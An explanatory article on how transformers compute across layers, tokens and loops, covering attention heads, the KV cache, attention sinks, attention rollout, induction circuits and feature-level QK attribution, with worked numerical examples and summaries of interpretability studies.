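# Multi-Step Computation in Transformers: Tracing It Across Layers, Tokens and Loops

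## How a transformer computes: layers, tokens and loops

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of text fragments and predicts the next one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. It is now the basis of nearly all large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents.

A transformer computes its output in many dependent steps. The text goes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer works from what the earlier ones produced. The model runs the whole stack once for each token, or fragment of text, that it writes, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Some recent models also send the text through the same layers several times before predicting a token. A calculation with intermediate results, such as a long sum, can happen across layers, tokens, loops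 or a mixture of them, which is much of why it is hard to work out afterwards how a model got its answer.

### From a prompt to the residual stream

A tokenizer, a program that runs before the network, splits the prompt "Paris is in" into three tokens, "Paris", "is" and "in". Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The translation model of 2017 had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, and Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists about 200,000 for a model of November 2026. For each token in the prompt, a transformer looks up an embedding, which is a learned list of numbers. The lookup ignores word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added another vector that encodes each token's position. Many later models encode position in the attention step instead.

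From then on each of the three positions has a vector of its own, and the layers change it only by adding to it. This running total is the residual stream. For layer number l, at any one position:

x(l+1) = x(l) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

The attention term brings in information from other positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward network) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each neuron as a pattern detector that adds a fixed vector to the stream when it detects its pattern there, scaled by how strongly the neuron activates. In most designs, the attention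 term is added first and the MLP takes the sum as its input, so a single layer contains two dependent steps. Attention and the MLP also each rescale their input before using it, which the equation leaves out.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared the residual stream to a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers read from it and write to it, and whatever one layer writes stays there until another layer cancels it by adding the negative. Layer 30 can therefore directly read what layer 2 wrote. They estimate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so many signals have to share the same space, and the stream's raw values are hard to interpret.

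A few recent models use more than one stream. *GHC* (2026) describes hyper-connections, which keep several parallel streams per position, typically no more than four, and can mix them between layers with a small matrix. Tencent's Hy4 uses four streams.

### One attention head, with numbers

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. At every position, a head multiplies the stream vector by three learned matrices to get three much shorter vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers: a query, a key and a value. The score with which position i reads from position j is the product of the query at i and the key at j, divided by the square root of their length d:

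score(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their sum. These weights are the attention pattern. In a language model, a position may read only from itself and earlier positions. A mask enforces this by setting the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

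Suppose an MLP in an early layer has recognised "Paris" and added a direction meaning "France" to the stream at that token's position. A head in a later layer is now working at the last token, "in", where the model predicts the next word. The head's query is (2, 0, 2, 0), so d is 4 and the divisor is 2. The numbers are invented and much smaller than in a real model, but the arithmetic is the same.

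| Position read | Key | Query · key | Score | Attention weight | What the head would copy from there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (3, 0, 1, 0) | 8 | 4 | 0.844 | (5, 0) |
| is | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.042 | (0, 1) |
| in | (1, 0, 1, 2) | 4 | 2 | 0.114 | (0, 2) |

In the last column, the first number is the amount of "France" and the second is the amount of some grammatical signal. The head multiplies each row's pair of numbers by the row's weight and adds the results, which gives 4.22 of "France" and 0.27 of the grammatical signal. It then adds this total to the stream at "in", which moves the fact about Paris two positions to the right.

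In this example, the QK circuit, which combines the query and key matrices, determined where the head read from. The OV circuit, which combines the value matrix with an output matrix that writes back to the stream, determined what it copied. Either can change without the other. Flipping the sign of the OV circuit leaves the attention pattern unchanged, with 0.844 on "Paris", but makes the head subtract 4.22 of "France". With the original OV circuit, changing the query to (0, 2, 0, 0) makes the weights 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212, so most of the attention goes to "is" and the head adds only 1.06 of "France".

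Elhage and colleagues used a thought experiment to justify treating the two separately. They imagined running a model once, recording all its attention patterns, and then running it again with those patterns frozen. If the model has attention layers but no MLPs, the second run is linear, because the only nonlinear step was choosing where to read. The scores for the next token are then a weighted sum over the input tokens.

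The split also leads to a characteristic mistake, which they often saw in single-layer models. Suppose one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely by attending from "in" or "at" back to "keep". The information it copies from "keep" cannot depend on which of the two words it is attending from, so it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Deeper models have more ways to avoid this, because a later head's queries, keys and values can contain what earlier heads wrote (composition).

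### From the last vector to the next token

After the final layer, the model multiplies the stream at the last position, "in", by an unembedding matrix. This yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the vocabulary held only "France", "Europe" and "the", with logits of 6, 5 and 2, their probabilities would be 72, 27 and 1 per cent. One run from input tokens to next-token probabilities is called a forward pass.

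The last vector is a sum, so the logits are too, apart from the rescaling before the unembedding. Ferrando and colleagues write the logits with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP and one for the original embedding. A researcher can use these terms to see how much a particular head contributed directly to the logit for "France", but not how much it contributed indirectly through later layers.

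### Token by token: the KV cache

A forward pass yields probabilities for one next token. To produce text, the model picks a token, usually with some randomness, appends it and runs again. When "France" is appended to "Paris is in", the results for the first three positions stay the same at every layer, because the mask prevents them from attending to later positions. To avoid recomputing them, the model stores the keys and values of all past positions, for every layer, in the KV cache. It can discard old queries, because a position's query is used only to compute that position's own attention.

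With the cache, the attention work for each new token grows in proportion to the length of the text. Without it, the work grows with the square of the length, according to *Beyond Speedup* (2026). The first pass processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache (prefilling), and each later pass adds one position (decoding).

The cache takes up a lot of memory. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, measured 2.18 gigabytes for 4,096 tokens in LLaMA-2-7B, a small model even then. They also tested how small the cache could be in models of that generation by discarding the entry with the lowest attention at each step. Three model families predicted the text of whole books almost as well with an eighth of the cache. Answering questions about details in long documents required about half.

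Since then, developers have built a more compact memory into the models themselves. In the layers that *cuDNN Linear Attention* (2026) describes, each new token adds the product of its key and value to a matrix that later queries read. The matrix has a fixed size, which limits how much it can store. By March 2026, several open-weight families, including Qwen 3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, had hybrid designs with this kind of memory, according to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*.

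### Up, right, and down only through the token

We can picture the computation as a grid, with tokens running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Within a forward pass, information can move up through the layers, and right when a later position reads from an earlier one. It cannot move down, and the mask prevents it from moving left.

Whenever information moves to a later token, it also moves up through the layers. When layer 10 at the word "in" reads from "Paris", it reads the stream as layer 9 left it, and what it writes is available from layer 10 upward. The longest chain of dependent layers in one forward pass is therefore the number of layers in the model, regardless of the prompt's length. GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, had 96 layers, so no path through a single forward pass could cross more than 96.

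The KV cache does not get around this limit. It preserves results from the upper layers, but only the upper layers of later positions can read them. If a conclusion first appears in layer 80 at one token, layer 5 at the next token cannot read it from the cache. In a standard transformer, the conclusion can reach the lower layers only through the sampled token, which enters the first layer as a new embedding. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through the text that the model writes. Each token in that text, chosen from a vocabulary of 200,000, carries at most about 18 bits, while the vector it came from has thousands of numbers.

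Other designs pass more information from late layers to early ones by feeding a late vector back in at the bottom. Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical explainers on language models, described one such experiment, the full-bandwidth transformer, in September 2026. It blends the final vector of the previous token with the embedding of the token just sampled, so the next pass starts from both. Replacing attention with recurrent layers does not send information back down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that information in such a model still goes only up or right, although it can now take many dependent steps to the right within one layer.

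### Three kinds of repetition

People describe all sorts of things in these models as "recurrent", and it is not always clear what they mean. The word comes from the recurrent neural network, or RNN, which the transformer largely replaced. A classic RNN reads a text one token at a time. At each step it combines the new token with a hidden state of fixed size and overwrites that state, using the same weights every time:

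h(t) = f(h(t−1), token(t))

An RNN has to fit everything it retains from the text so far into its state h. Each state depends on the one before, so the steps cannot run in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues gave this as the reason for dropping recurrence. The number of sequential operations in an RNN layer grows with the length of the text, while an attention layer needs a constant number.

| | What repeats | Weights | What passes to the next step | New token at each step |
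|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic RNN | one cell, along the text | the same | a hidden state of fixed size, overwritten | yes |
| Successive layers | attention and MLP, up the stack | different | the residual stream | no |
| Token-by-token generation | the whole network, along the text | the same | the chosen token and a growing KV cache | yes |
| Looped layers | a block of layers, up the stack | the same | the residual stream | no |

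The ordinary stack of layers is recurrent only in a loose sense. Each layer applies the same form of operation and adds its result to the same vector, but layer 7 has different weights from layer 6 and may do something unrelated. The number of layers is also fixed, so the stack cannot run for longer on a harder problem.

Token-by-token generation has a better claim. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) writes it in nearly the same form as an RNN, with the KV cache as the state:

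(cache(t), output(t)) = f(cache(t−1), token(t))

Oren and colleagues therefore classed the transformer as an RNN with an unlimited number of states, one for each token. Two differences from an ordinary RNN matter for tracing a computation. First, a transformer adds entries to its cache without changing the old ones, so a record of every earlier position survives. Second, each token lengthens the chain of steps behind an RNN's hidden state, whereas a transformer computes each cache entry from the tokens in at most one pass through its layers. The chain grows longer in a transformer only through the tokens the model writes.

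Looped layers repeat computation in a third way. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) defines a looped transformer as one that gets part or all of its depth by repeatedly applying shared layers to the same hidden representation, and also calls this "recurrent depth". In its simplest form, the update is h(r+1) = F(h(r)), where r counts the passes. Like an RNN, a looped transformer uses one set of weights to overwrite one state repeatedly, but it does this through the depth of the network instead of along the text. The definition excludes methods that only add computation elsewhere, such as in extra token positions used for intermediate reasoning.

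The three kinds can occur together. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model that Raschka uses as his example, has 22 layers with different weights and runs all of them twice in each forward pass. To write 100 tokens, it makes 100 forward passes of 44 layer applications each.

### Features, circuits, ablations and probes

A feature is a direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input) that stands for a recognisable property, such as "France" in the example above. Features differ from neurons because a single neuron often responds to a mixture of unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for training a separate network to pick out features.

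A circuit is the set of components and connections that together carry out one behaviour. The components may be features, or coarser parts such as whole heads and MLPs. (The "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" are an older and narrower use of the word, for matrices inside a single head.)

An ablation removes a component, for example by setting its output to zero, to see what the model does without it. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. If a probe can predict from layer 12 that the text is about France, the activations there contain that information, but the model may not use it. Testing whether it does requires an ablation or some other intervention.

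## What a single attention pattern shows and what it leaves out

An attention pattern is one of the easiest things to extract from a transformer. Researchers usually draw it as a heatmap over the text, with darker shading on the words that a head gave more weight. The darker words are not necessarily the reasons for the output, though they are easy to read that way.

The pattern shows where one head in one layer read from, but not what the head copied. In the "Paris is in" example, the weight on "Paris" was the same whether the head added "France" or subtracted it. The weight also doesn't show why the query matched that key or whether any later layer used the result. If the head is in layer 20, the vector it reads at "Paris" contains everything the previous 19 layers wrote there, which may have little to do with the word.

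### The dispute of 2019

Researchers added attention to recurrent networks before the transformer existed, and many papers presented the attention weights as explanations of what those networks did. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the weights were in fact explanations. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, followed by a single attention layer. They trained versions of it to classify film reviews, news articles and hospital notes, and to answer questions about a text.

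If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words mattered. The gradient, for example, measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the input at each word. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), the agreement between attention and gradients was about 0.4 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts on hockey and baseball.

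Different weights should also lead to a different prediction. Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled the weights among the words while keeping the rest of the trained network fixed, and in many cases the output barely changed. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the output within 0.01 of its original value. For one negative film review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the altered weights on "was", yet the model gave the review the same score. Heatmaps of the two sets would suggest contradictory explanations for that score.

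Some of their results were more favorable to attention. Shuffling the attention weights did change the output for hospital notes about patients with diabetes, where a few words decide the answer. And when they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple network that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks. They suspected that the BiLSTM had caused the weaker agreement, because it mixes information from the whole text into each word's vector before attention is applied. A heatmap then shades the original word, although the vector at that position may mostly contain information about other words.

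Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found more evidence for this. They set chosen attention weights in trained text classifiers to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one and checked whether the classification changed. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in one set of models, tested on four datasets, 84 to 90 per cent of documents kept their classification after either removal, even though these models typically attended to ten or fewer sentences. Removing items in order of their gradients often changed the classification with fewer removals than removing them in order of weight. In models that did not mix information between words before the attention layer, it took far fewer removals to change the classification.

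Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*, arguing that some of the datasets were poor tests. On one set of news articles, a model with equal weights on all words had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention. Altering the weights proves little if a model hardly needs attention. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, without changing the parts of the network that compute them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to reproduce the original predictions with different attention. They succeeded, but the resulting weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's.

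Wiegreffe and Pinter also passed the weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the learned weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from the models they had trained to attend differently. The learned weights therefore contained information about which words matter. They still accepted that alternative weights exist, and that this should worry anyone who wants a single true explanation of a prediction. They distinguished plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which describe what the model did.

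None of these classifiers was a transformer, so the numbers are only of historical interest. Mixing is a worse problem in today's models because a transformer mixes positions again in every layer. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also still applies. A researcher who edits a pattern by hand may create one that the model would never produce, and the model's response to it may be just as unnatural.

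A model can also attend to the right place and still give the wrong answer. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases in which a model's attention falls on the correct region of an image while its text gives the wrong attribute for that region. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) ran three tests on the heatmaps of medical vision-language models, including one that covered parts of the image to see whether the highlighted parts mattered most. Every vision-language model failed at least one test, while classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, conclude from the dispute that attention patterns are useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by intervening in the model. Interventions can also mislead, because later components can compensate for a removed head.

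### Weight times value

A large weight can have little effect simply because there is little to copy. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote a head's output at position i as a sum with one term for each position j that it reads:

output(i) = sum over j of weight(i, j) × f(x(j))

Here x(j) is the vector at position j, and f applies the head's value and output matrices to it. They proposed measuring the length of each whole term instead of the weight alone. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2, twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

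Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, a transformer from 2018 that fills in missing words. BERT's input has a separator token after each passage, and many heads give it a large attention weight. Earlier researchers had noticed that changing this weight hardly affected BERT's predictions. On 992 samples of Wikipedia text, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the large weights multiplied short vectors, so the heads copied little from the separators. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary words.

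Common words also had much shorter vectors than rare words, although a word's frequency was almost unrelated to its average attention weight. A heatmap of the weights would not show this difference in length.

Even a long vector may have little effect on later layers, because none of them reads the direction it points in or because another head writes the opposite vector and cancels it.

### Attention sinks

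BERT's separators are an early example of an attention sink, a token that gets a lot of weight but has little content. In current language models, the sink is usually the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token often gets the highest weight in 98 per cent of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models.

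A common explanation for attention sinks is that softmax makes a head's weights sum to one, even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. If the head puts most of its weight on a token with a very short value vector, it adds almost nothing to the stream. Models come to depend on such a token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts how Xiao and colleagues discovered this dependence when they tried to save memory by keeping only recent tokens in the KV cache. Prediction error rose by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens dropped out, and keeping four of them restored the model's performance. Some newer designs can shut off a head's output with a gate, which removes the need for a sink.

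That explains why a sink might be useful to a head, but not why the sink is the first token. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, traced this to the mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so its values pass through attention unchanged, while later tokens get an average over several positions. Averages vary less, which makes the first token an outlier. In Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from 2023, this outlier activates a few unusually strong neurons in an early MLP. They write huge values into a few dimensions of the residual stream, and from the next layer on, these values dominate the match between queries and keys. When Li and colleagues prevented the token at position 10 from attending to any earlier position, it became a sink too.

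*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) describes a different mechanism in the smallest version of GPT-2. Every query in the model includes a query bias, which is the same for all tokens. The model also adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. The first MLP turns the vector for position 1 into a few very large numbers, and the key matrices line these up with the query bias, so every later position gives the first one a high score. Ran-Milo and colleagues changed parts of the model one at a time and measured the average attention weight that tokens in the second half of 40-token texts gave the first position.

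| Change to GPT-2 | Average weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Erase the first token's word embedding | 0.561 |

The word itself made almost no difference. The result for the swapped position vector counts against Li and colleagues' account, at least as a general one, because the first token could still attend only to itself, but the sink almost disappeared. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce sinks in different ways, since models without a query bias, or without learned position vectors, also have them. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another circuit, which spans two layers and also works without meaningful content.

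It is not clear whether sinks help a model. Peng and colleagues found that training went better when the sink formed earlier, whereas Li and colleagues sped up training with a change that suppressed it. Researchers also disagree about whether the sink is empty. Some think models use it to store information for later, and *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent analysis in which it holds global information that affects the generated text. A heavy weight on the first token often means that a head had no relevant token to attend to, but it is worth checking the value vector before assuming so.

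### Multiplying patterns across layers

Value vectors help with the question of how much a head copied. They do not show which input tokens the copied material originally came from. To estimate that, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout. For each layer, they average the patterns of all heads into one matrix W. They then mix it half and half with the identity matrix I, which stands for the part of the residual stream that stays at its own position:

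A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Multiplying the A matrices of successive layers adds up all the paths from each input token to each final position.

Suppose that in layer 1, "is" puts 0.8 of its weight on "Paris" and 0.2 on itself, while "in" puts 0.1 on "Paris", 0.1 on "is" and 0.8 on itself. In layer 2, "in" puts 0.9 on "is", 0.1 on itself and none on "Paris". From the second pattern alone, "Paris" looks irrelevant to "in", but rollout includes two paths between them. The path through "is" has a strength of 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, where each factor is half the attention weight because of the mixing with I. The other path reaches "in" in layer 1 and stays there, with a strength of 0.05 × 0.55 ≈ 0.03, where the 0.55 includes 0.5 from I. The total rollout weight for "Paris" is therefore about 0.21.

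Abnar and Zuidema tested the method on a six-layer transformer that they had trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, the raw attention weights had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, and rollout had 0.71. The improvement was smaller when they compared both with gradients (0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout). On DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, neither correlated much with gradients (0.09 and 0.13).

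Rollout is still used, mainly for image models. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) uses it instead of the last layer's pattern because it follows attention through every layer. But rollout leaves out the value and output matrices, normalisation and the MLPs, as *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) acknowledges, so it counts a head that subtracts "France" the same as one that adds it.

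Sinks make rollout more misleading in a language model. If every position puts 60 per cent of its attention on the first token in every layer, which is close to the GPT-2 average in the table, each step of rollout multiplies the other tokens' combined share by 0.7. After 12 layers that share is 1.4 per cent, and rollout assigns the rest to a token from which the heads may have copied almost nothing. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without a mask, and warned that in masked models rollout would favour early tokens unless researchers corrected for it.

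### What one head does on different texts

People also tend to describe a head's job from its patterns on a few examples. In May 2026 Anthropic released a tool for checking such descriptions against a much wider range of text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tried it on Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the company's smaller models.

Earlier work had found a head in an early layer that attends from each line break to a previous one and helps to compute the width of a line of text. Luger and colleagues saw that it also attends from the second part of many long words to the first, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", which the tokenizer splits in two. The tokenizer also splits years from 1000 to 1999 after the first digit, and the head attends from "776" to "1" in "1776". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours,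 which suggests that they are unrelated.

When Luger and colleagues tried one year after another in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The patterns they had looked at before gave no sign of a cut-off. Those examples and an analysis of the features involved had both suggested that the head handled all the years the tokenizer splits.

A second head attended to the correct option in multiple-choice questions, which had made it look specialised for them, but none of the texts on which it was most active contained one. In the cases Luger and colleagues examined, the head read from whatever earlier layers had marked as relevant, such as the right label for a piece of text. Their best guess is that this is one general behaviour, but they are not fully convinced.

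Even a clear attention pattern can also leave out why the head attends where it does. In a poem, another head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Luger and colleagues broke the attention score down into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query and one at the key (QK attribution). The largest contribution came from a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, paired with one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head was matching rhymes and copying the line break.

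### Why "Ivory" attended to "a"

The hardest case was a head in the middle layers that attends mostly between names of places, people and teams. In sentences that Luger and colleagues wrote for it, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić had played for Real Madrid. From "Europe" it attended to Zambia, the only non-European country in a list, so the head seemed to pick out whatever did not belong.

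The test used 185 sentences, each of which named five cities and placed them all in one country, though one city was always foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head gave the foreign city the most weight of the five when attending from the country's position.

The head's query and key vectors showed how this works. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. A country's query had an average similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with the keys of cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities were mildly similar (0.17), so the head's query and key matrices had reversed the sign of that similarity.

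On ordinary text the head was much harder to understand. In one passage it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87, though the two words are unrelated. But in the QK attribution, the strongest pair matched a feature for Ivory Coast in the query with one for Zambia in the key. The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and Ivory Coast was the only other country in it.

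Luger and colleagues then replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. It was 0.10 with Lusaka, the Zambian capital. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, well above Zambia but far below the original, so whether a country fits the passage is probably not the only thing that affects the weight.

The word "a" has no connection with Zambia, so some earlier component must have put the Zambian feature there. The only Zambian word before it was "chikumbuso", the name of a nonprofit. Luger and colleagues looked for a head that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found one in an earlier layer. Its OV circuit writes the features that the later head's keys respond to. This is K-composition, in which one head writes to a position and a later head uses what it wrote as part of a key. Here, the earlier head copied "Zambia" from "chikumbuso" to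 "a", and the later head read it there when attending from "Ivory".

The evidence is stronger for the query's role than for the earlier head's. Swapping the country changes the query, and the weight responded as predicted. The evidence for the earlier head is that it attends to the right word and writes the right features. A direct test would be to disable it and see whether the weight on "a" falls. Luger and colleagues also think this head does more than pick out the odd one, since many of the texts on which it is active do not clearly fit that description.

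## How attention heads in different layers work together

The head that attended from "Ivory" to "a" seems to have depended on an earlier head, which had copied "Zambia" to that position. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition by which of the later head's inputs contains the earlier head's output. In K-composition, the output is part of a key, as it was at "a", and changes how strongly other positions attend to that one. In Q-composition, it is part of the query and changes where the later head reads from. In V-composition, it is part of the value, so the attention pattern stays the same but the later head passes on information that the earlier head copied from another position.

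The three kinds are possible because the residual stream is a sum. Suppose an earlier head has added the vector o to the stream vector x at some position. The later head multiplies the total by its key matrix K, and the match with a query q splits into two parts:

q · K(x + o) = q · Kx + q · Ko

The last term is the K-composition. It can easily be close to zero, because a head reads from and writes to only a small part of the residual stream, typically between a hundredth and a tenth of its dimensions, and two heads may use different parts.

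### Virtual heads and the number of paths

When two heads compose through values, they act together like a single head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. If the first head has attention pattern A1 and OV matrix W1, and the second has A2 and W2, the virtual head moves information between tokens according to the pattern A2A1 and transforms it by the matrix W2W1. Suppose both heads put 0.9 of their weight on the previous token and 0.1 on the current one. The virtual head then puts 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on the token two places back, where neither real head attends. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already move information from two tokens back.

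Attention rollout multiplies patterns in the same way, but leaves out W2W1.

A model has far more virtual heads than real ones. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, and these 144 heads form 9,504 pairs in different layers and 380,160 triples. At each layer, information can go through any of the 12 heads or stay in the residual stream. These 13 options per layer give 13^12, or about 23 trillion, paths through the whole model. This count ignores MLPs, the choice of token positions, and composition through queries and keys.

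Most of these paths may contribute very little. Elhage and colleagues measured how much virtual heads mattered in a two-layer model without MLPs by recording its attention patterns, then running it several more times with those patterns frozen. In the first of these runs, they recorded each head's output without adding it to the stream, so only the original embeddings reached the model's output. In the second, they added the head outputs recorded in the first, which let information pass through one head but not two. The third run let information pass through two heads, which improved the predictions only slightly. The researchers suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models. Because the patterns were frozen, the test did not measure composition through queries or keys, which turned out to be the important kind in this model.

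### The induction circuit

If a text contains the tokens A B C A, a model that uses the repetition will predict B next. Elhage and colleagues found that two-layer models do this with two heads, one in each layer, and called the second-layer head an induction head.

The head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and writes that previous token's identity into the residual stream. At position 2, the stream now encodes both the current token, B, and the previous token, A. At position 4, the induction head in the second layer forms its query from the current token, A, and matches keys that encode A as the previous token.

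| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Match with the query at position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing useful | no |
| 2 | B | "the token before was A" | yes |
| 3 | C | "the token before was B" | no |
| 4 | A | "the token before was C" | no |

The induction head therefore attends to position 2. Its OV circuit copies the token there, which raises the logit for B. This works because the first head has shifted the keys by one position. Without that shift, the second A would match the first A, and the induction head would copy A instead of B.

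The previous-token head does its useful work at position 2, before the second A appears. At position 4, where the model makes its prediction, the head attends to C, which is irrelevant. Seen alone, its attention pattern is a diagonal stripe, which suggests a head for word order or local grammar, with no connection to repetition.

The induction head's pattern is more informative, since it highlights the token that the model is about to predict. Any two tokens would have produced the same pattern, but a reader could easily conclude that the model associates A with B in meaning. The pattern also gives no weight to the first A, even though that token is the reason B matched. Elhage and colleagues point out that gradients can miss the first A too. Once softmax has put nearly all the weight on B, a small change to B's key hardly affects the result.

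To rule out learned associations, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right places. Repeated random sequences are now a standard test. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) counts a head as an induction head if, during the repeat, its average attention to the token that followed the current token's first occurrence exceeds 0.3. This prefix-matching score measures only where the head attends. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), a study of which training texts produce induction heads, a similar score worked less well than one that also measured copying.

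The circuit needs two layers. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), single-layer models failed this type of task, while in a two-layer model both kinds of head formed at about the same time in training, just as the error dropped. Larger models also depend on previous-token heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing eight of them from Pythia 1B, an open research model, cut its rate of correct completions on synthetic repeats from 4.05 per cent to zero, while removing a matched random set left the rate at 4.40 per cent. The starting rate was very low, however, and the contrast was weaker in another model, OLMoE, where removing the previous-token heads cut the rate from 4.80 to 0.30 per cent but removing random heads also cut it to 1.30 per cent.

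Real induction circuits are also more complicated than the two-head version. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the code behind their diagram of composition. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that, besides copying after an exact match, the same circuit can produce smoothed estimates like those of classical n-gram models, which predict words from counts of short sequences. Masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks using text on both sides, also need composition through queries. According to *Induction in Both Directions* (2026), an earlier head has to supply the query with information about a neighbouring token because the current token is hidden.

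### Breaking a score into pairs of features

The induction circuit is unusually easy to describe because it matches identical tokens. Attention heads in a large model usually match more abstract properties, such as the rhyme in the poem. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the core remaining problem in understanding attention is why models attend where they do. They could already describe what heads move, but their methods took the attention patterns as given.

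Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this with QK attribution. They first trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a stream vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, plus a constant bias and an error. Because a score is the product of a query and a key, replacing the stream vectors at both positions with sums of features turns it into a sum over pairs:

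score = (1/√d) × sum over i and j of a(i) × b(j) × (Q f(i) · K f(j)) + terms with biases and errors

Here f(i) is the direction of feature i, a(i) is its activation at the query position, and b(j) is the activation of feature j at the key position. Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that the product in the last bracket depends only on the model's weights. This product measures how strongly a pair of features would attract attention if both were active.

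In the "Paris is in" example, the score from "in" to "Paris" was 4. With invented features, and ignoring biases and errors, it might break down like this:

| Feature at "in" | Feature at "Paris" | Activations | Strength of the pair | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a place comes next | city | 2 × 3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| a place comes next | first word | 2 × 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| preposition | city | 1 × 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
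| preposition | first word | 1 × 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The four contributions add up to 4, and the first explains most of the score.

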